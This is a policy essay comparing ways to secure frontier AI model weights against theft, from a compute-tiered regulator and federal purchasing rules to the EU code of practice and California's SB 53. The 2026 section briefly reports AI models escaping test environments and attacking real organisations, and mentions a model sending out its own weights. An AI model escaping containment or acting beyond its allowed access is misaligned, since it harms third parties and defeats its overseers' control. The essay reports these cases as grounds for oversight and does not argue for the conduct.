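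Every design needs a detailed standard for protecting weights, and none existed when Mitch and colleagues wrote in 2025. They expected the standards institute NIST to develop one and suggested using RAND's security levels in the meantime. NIST's usual process of drafts and public comment may be too slow for AI, so NIST has started a pilot project to publish rough "zero drafts" early. But an early draft could lock in a practice before anyone knows whether it works.

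### Designation with a binding standard

The president can designate a critical infrastructure sector without Congress, but a binding security standard for private companies would normally require legislation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for designation, asked for enforceable standards at AI data centres but made no specific recommendation about model weights. Congress could require developers of certain models to prevent their weights from being copied and let CISA enforce the requirement, as it enforced the chemical security rules until 2023. Mitch and colleagues name CISA as one of several agencies that could run an AI scheme.

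The main advantage is that one agency would deal with both outages and theft. For example, if a developer wanted to open a backup data centre, the same officials could ask how it would protect the extra copy of the weights.

However, the definition of critical infrastructure couldn't set which companies the standard covers, because the loss-of-function test leaves out unreleased models. Congress would have to define the covered companies by what their models can do or how those models were trained. Designation would then add little to the protection of secrets except a regular channel to the government. CISA would also need specialist staff while it is still trying to refill its core teams.

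### A separate law and regulator

Mitch and colleagues call their version of this design SAFE-AI. Congress would turn the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation into a regulator and put a five-member board, confirmed by the Senate, in charge of its major decisions. The regulator would sort models into tiers by the amount of computation used to train them.

- Above 10²⁶ operations, a developer would need a plan for defending against states and would face regular audits and test attacks by government hackers.
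- Between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations, it would have to meet a fixed list of basic controls and undergo a yearly audit.
- Below 10²³ operations, it would register the model, meet basic standards and certify its own compliance.

Training happens before release, so the thresholds would cover a model that nobody outside the company has used, a clear improvement on the loss-of-function test. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A small, specialised model for designing toxins might fall into the lowest tier, where its developer would assess itself.

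Fixed thresholds would also become less strict over time. If better methods keep halving the computing needed for a given ability every eight months, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take an eighth of that, or 2.5 × 10²⁵, in two years. A new model with the same abilities would then fall in the middle tier. The board would have to keep lowering the thresholds to compensate.

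For the top tier, the study proposes a mix of specific controls and required results. One sample requirement is that a developer prevent "sophisticated nation-state actors" from accessing, copying or tampering with weights, by whatever means the developer chooses. The summary describes the scheme as able to defend against states, but a footnote sets the target at roughly RAND's SL3 and SL4. Only SL5 is designed to stop a state that has made stealing a particular model a top priority, so such a state might still succeed.

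The scheme's reporting rules would suit secret theft better than CISA's pending rule does. A developer would report serious incidents within 72 hours and send quarterly summaries of attempted intrusions, unusual activity and how long its staff took to notice them. Inspectors might see a pattern in small anomalies that the company had dismissed one by one. Employees could also report confidentially that their company had skipped a control or falsified a report.

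A company that failed an audit would first get a deadline, such as 30 days for a critical security failure and 90 days for a moderate one. After that, the sample fines start at $100,000. For the worst violations, they start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, but the study suggests capping the total at a share of revenue, such as 2 percent. Under that cap, a developer with $20 billion in revenue could owe up to $400 million, while a start-up with $5 million in revenue and a dangerous unreleased model could owe at most $100,000, even for the worst violations.

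For a company like that, the regulator's power to suspend training would matter more than the fines. Suspending training would put pressure on the company without interrupting any public service. The regulator could also suspend a model's deployment, but this might cut off hospitals or banks that rely on the model, and the weights would stay on the same badly protected servers unless the company moved them.

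### Conditions on federal purchasing

The government could instead refuse to buy AI from developers with poor security. Mitch and colleagues propose building on FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. The White House budget office would issue a policy, and the officials who write federal purchasing rules would add a matching contract clause. Because this would use existing procurement rules, it could start sooner than a scheme that needs a new law.

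Each developer would hire an approved outside assessor, submit a security plan and receive an authorisation for a limited period, such as two years. The developer would need a new assessment after a major change to the model. If it didn't correct a serious problem, the government could suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

The required security level would depend on how agencies used the model. Work with personnel records would require SL1 to SL3, and work with law enforcement data would require SL4. Models that handled Secret or Top Secret information would need SL5, which RAND judged unachievable in 2024. For its most sensitive work, the government might therefore have to lower the requirement or go without the best models.

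The scheme sets levels this way because its purpose is mainly to keep agencies from relying on a corrupted model. A model that helps with office paperwork would be in the lowest group even if a thief could use it to attack a power grid. The scheme would also have to extend beyond the servers that agencies use, because a thief could take the weights from a research server instead. Mitch and colleagues note that developers can already sell models to the government through approved cloud services without applying all the same controls to the places where they develop the models.

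Companies that don't want federal business could ignore the conditions, as they can ignore the Pentagon's rules for defence contractors. This limits how strict the conditions can be, because the government loses access to a model if its developer rejects them.

### Certification and voluntary cooperation

In the study's certification scheme, developers would form a consortium, agree on a security standard and pay outside auditors to check that they met it. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's decisions. A public register would list the certified models.

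Industry experts might write a better standard than officials would, because they know which controls are cheap and effective and could update the standard quickly when attackers changed their methods. Companies that helped write the rules might also follow them more willingly. Mitch and colleagues worry that under a government regulator, some companies would do only the minimum needed to pass an inspection.

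The weakness is enforcement. The study found that even the industry bodies for the electricity grid and payment cards depend on government-authorised powers, and no AI body has such powers. A consortium could take away a company's certificate and publish the reason, but if it announced that the company protects its weights badly, thieves would also learn where to try. The proposed regulator would have the same problem if it published the nature of each violation. Naming a company only after it had fixed the fault would be safer.

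Under looser cooperation, each company would decide what help to accept. Besides the threat warnings and test attacks that officials could offer, Mitch and colleagues suggest joint research on security hardware, including physically tamper-resistant devices to hold a model's weights. This research would be useful under any of the designs, because a regulator can't sensibly require a device that nobody has built at the necessary size.

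### The EU code of practice and California's SB 53

The EU and California already have rules that mention model weights. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models.

Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to protect these models against theft and unauthorised release throughout the models' lives. They must set a security goal that identifies the attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others the company expects. The goal therefore has to cover state attackers only if the company expects them. After the September advisory on distillation, a leading developer would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect interest from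 states.

The code exempts a model from these security commitments if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. This makes sense for secrecy, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights out of their systems, and within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. They must report theft even if no service stops, although, as with CISA's rule, the deadline runs only from when the company finds out.

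California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, relies mainly on publication. A frontier model developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum level of security and doesn't single out nation-states as a threat. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

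SB 53 is unusual in focusing on unreleased weights, but its incident reporting rules are much weaker than the EU code's. A theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole weights without causing such harm, the developer might not have to report the theft under that heading.

Almost two months before SB 53 became law, *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) criticised a similar proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for a national transparency requirement. Arnold, a political scientist who has written books about the harms of government secrecy, argued that disclosure can't protect a company from spies. That is true, but a published promise does give officials something to enforce. However, companies write these promises themselves and can narrow them, as Anthropic did when it excluded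 some insiders from its security standard.

Arnold proposes stricter rules for more dangerous models. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to be open about their safety tests, while the state would enforce secrecy for their weights and most sensitive methods. For high-risk models, the government would audit the data centres, vet the staff and treat both the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. This is one of the few proposals to give algorithmic secrets the same protection as weights. The risk tiers would depend on abilities such as long-term planning and usefulness for weapons, which reflect a model's danger more directly than computing power does but are harder to measure.

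### What the measures of 2026 do about theft

Most of the American proposals and agreements of 2026 concern how companies test and release models. The June executive order, for example, encourages developers to give the government and some infrastructure operators access to a new model 30 days before its release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An earlier draft proposed 90 days. Early access could help a water company prepare for new kinds of cyberattack. It also gives more people a chance to misuse an unreleased model, though developers would not need to share the weights if these people used the model through the developers' servers.

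In September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
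3. An outside auditor checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the results and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The layers mainly address dangers from the model's own behaviour, such as breaking into other organisations' computers. Mascellino mentions no commitment on stolen weights. An auditor could confirm that a company watches its model carefully without asking how many employees can copy it. The Accord also creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the White House had given developers until the end of the month to hire outside auditors. The companies could cheaply extend the arrangement by asking those auditors to examine weight security at the same time.

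CISA, the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI centre issued guidance in October after models escaped from test environments over the summer and attacked real organisations. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance is voluntary and focuses on containing models during tests. The agencies advise companies to search their systems for unauthorised communication, not to rely solely on other AI systems to supervise a model, and to invite outside auditors.

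Some of these measures would also hinder a thief. A test environment that blocks unexpected internet connections makes it harder for a spy, or the model itself, to send out the weights. But Johnson reports no recommendations about stolen weights, so a developer could follow the advice for every test environment and still leave the weights easy to copy from a separate storage server.

In early December, Congress was considering three serious frontier AI bills. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside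 AI companies.

The power to block a release does not by itself protect a model from theft before release. A blocked model may even become more attractive to steal, because no one can buy access to it. But the law could require the regulator to refuse approval until the developer's weight security was good enough. Evaluators who worked inside the companies would also be well placed to notice careless handling of weights, if their job included looking for it.

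The July version of the FRONTIER Act included independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The study's SAFE-AI scheme uses the same tools but differs in what inspectors check. Adding a few words to the law could extend audits of catastrophic risk to cover theft.

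### How the designs compare

For secrecy in particular, it matters whether the rules cover unreleased models and name state attackers, how anyone checks compliance, and what a developer should do when secrecy and continuity conflict.

| Design | Unreleased models | State attackers | Checks | Conflict with continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designation with a standard | Only if Congress includes them | Only if Congress names them | Depends on the law | No rule, and CISA's other work favours continuity |
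| Separate regulator | Yes, by training computing | Yes, in the top tier | Inspections and government test attacks | No rule, though the regulator could stop a service |
| Federal purchasing | Only if the assessment reaches development systems | Indirectly, through SL4 and SL5 | Outside assessors | No rule, though agencies could lose a service |
| Industry certification | If members register them | If members agree | Outside auditors | Left to members |
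| EU code | Yes, if the AI Act applies to the model | If the developer expects them | Reports to the AI Office | No rule |
| SB 53 | Yes, at large developers | Not named | Published frameworks and penalties | No rule |

The separate regulator does best on the first three points, mostly because Mitch and colleagues designed it with theft in mind. Congress could give CISA the same duties and powers as part of a designation, so the content of the standard matters more than which agency enforces it, though the agency's habits would affect how it handled hard cases.

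None of the designs deals with the conflict between secrecy and continuity, but RAND's list of security measures includes one answer, which is to put preventing leaks ahead of a company's other goals. Taken literally, this would mean shutting down a hospital's AI service at the first sign of an intruder near the weights. Mitch and colleagues found no detailed standard for this measure either.

A workable standard could require each developer to plan for a shutdown over suspected theft of its model weights. Its security plan would list the customers who can't do without the model, the parts of the service that staff could switch off separately, and the person who decides whether to shut down. The regulator would approve the plan before any emergency. Congress could also protect a developer that shut down in good faith from claims for broken service contracts. Without that protection, the developer's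 lawyers might advise waiting for proof of theft.

Government oversight could build on the October guidance, which recommends "shut down policies" for deciding when to take a model or a test offline. The guidance also calls for senior executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Johnson describes these policies as measures for models that misbehave in tests, but a company could add suspected theft to the reasons for a shutdown.

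### Cost, entrenchment and slower research

Critics of binding rules argue that strict security would be expensive, and Mitch and colleagues accept that their regulator would impose the heaviest costs of the schemes they compare. One reply is that a company that now spends more than its rivals on protecting its weights has less to spend on better models, and a shared rule would reduce that disadvantage. Anthropic asked the government in 2025 to develop security standards for AI, so at least one developer saw some benefit in shared standards. The argument doesn't apply to foreign competitors, who wouldn't have to follow American rules.

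Arnold argues that the government should treat security spending as a joint investment and help pay for it. That seems fair to the extent that the protection benefits people other than the developer's customers. It would also send public money to some of the world's richest companies, so Congress might prefer to supply things they can't easily buy, such as classified threat information and research on secure chips.

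A more serious objection is that strict rules for weights could protect large AI developers from new competitors. Defence contractors with fewer than 50 employees already report that the rules for classified information and cybersecurity keep them out of federal work, because they lack security staff and must keep paying for upgrades and assessments.

The usual reply is to reduce the duties of small companies, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done. This works less well for theft than for many other risks, because a small company can train or buy a dangerous model, and a thief would probably rather target that company than a large one with a full security department. It would be better to vary the rules by the model's danger and help small developers comply, for instance by letting them keep their weights with a cloud company that already meets the standard.

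Small companies also need to know the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers complained in August 2026 about the administration's unpublished federal framework for evaluating models, and that critics warned the government could be quietly deciding who got a head start. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

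There is a stronger case for keeping parts of a security standard secret, because a full description of a company's defences would help an attacker. But the general requirements can be public, as RAND's security levels are, while each company's plan stays confidential. Nolan quotes Trahan as arguing that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". An intelligence agency such as the NSA could still issue warnings and run test attacks, while a civilian regulator wrote the rules and answered to Congress for them.

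Security also slows research. Engineers who need permission to open a file run fewer experiments, and companies worry that this would help China catch up. A reply is that theft would help China catch up much faster. Which effect is larger depends on which secrets the rules cover. Restricting who can copy a finished weights file affects few people, while making training methods state secrets, as Arnold proposes for high-risk models, would affect nearly everyone in a research team.

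A cautious legislator could therefore start with protecting weights and leave the protection of most research methods to the companies. The outcome-based rules that Mitch and colleagues suggest would also help. Under such rules, a developer that could show it had stopped government hackers from stealing its weights would be free to choose the controls that least hindered its researchers.
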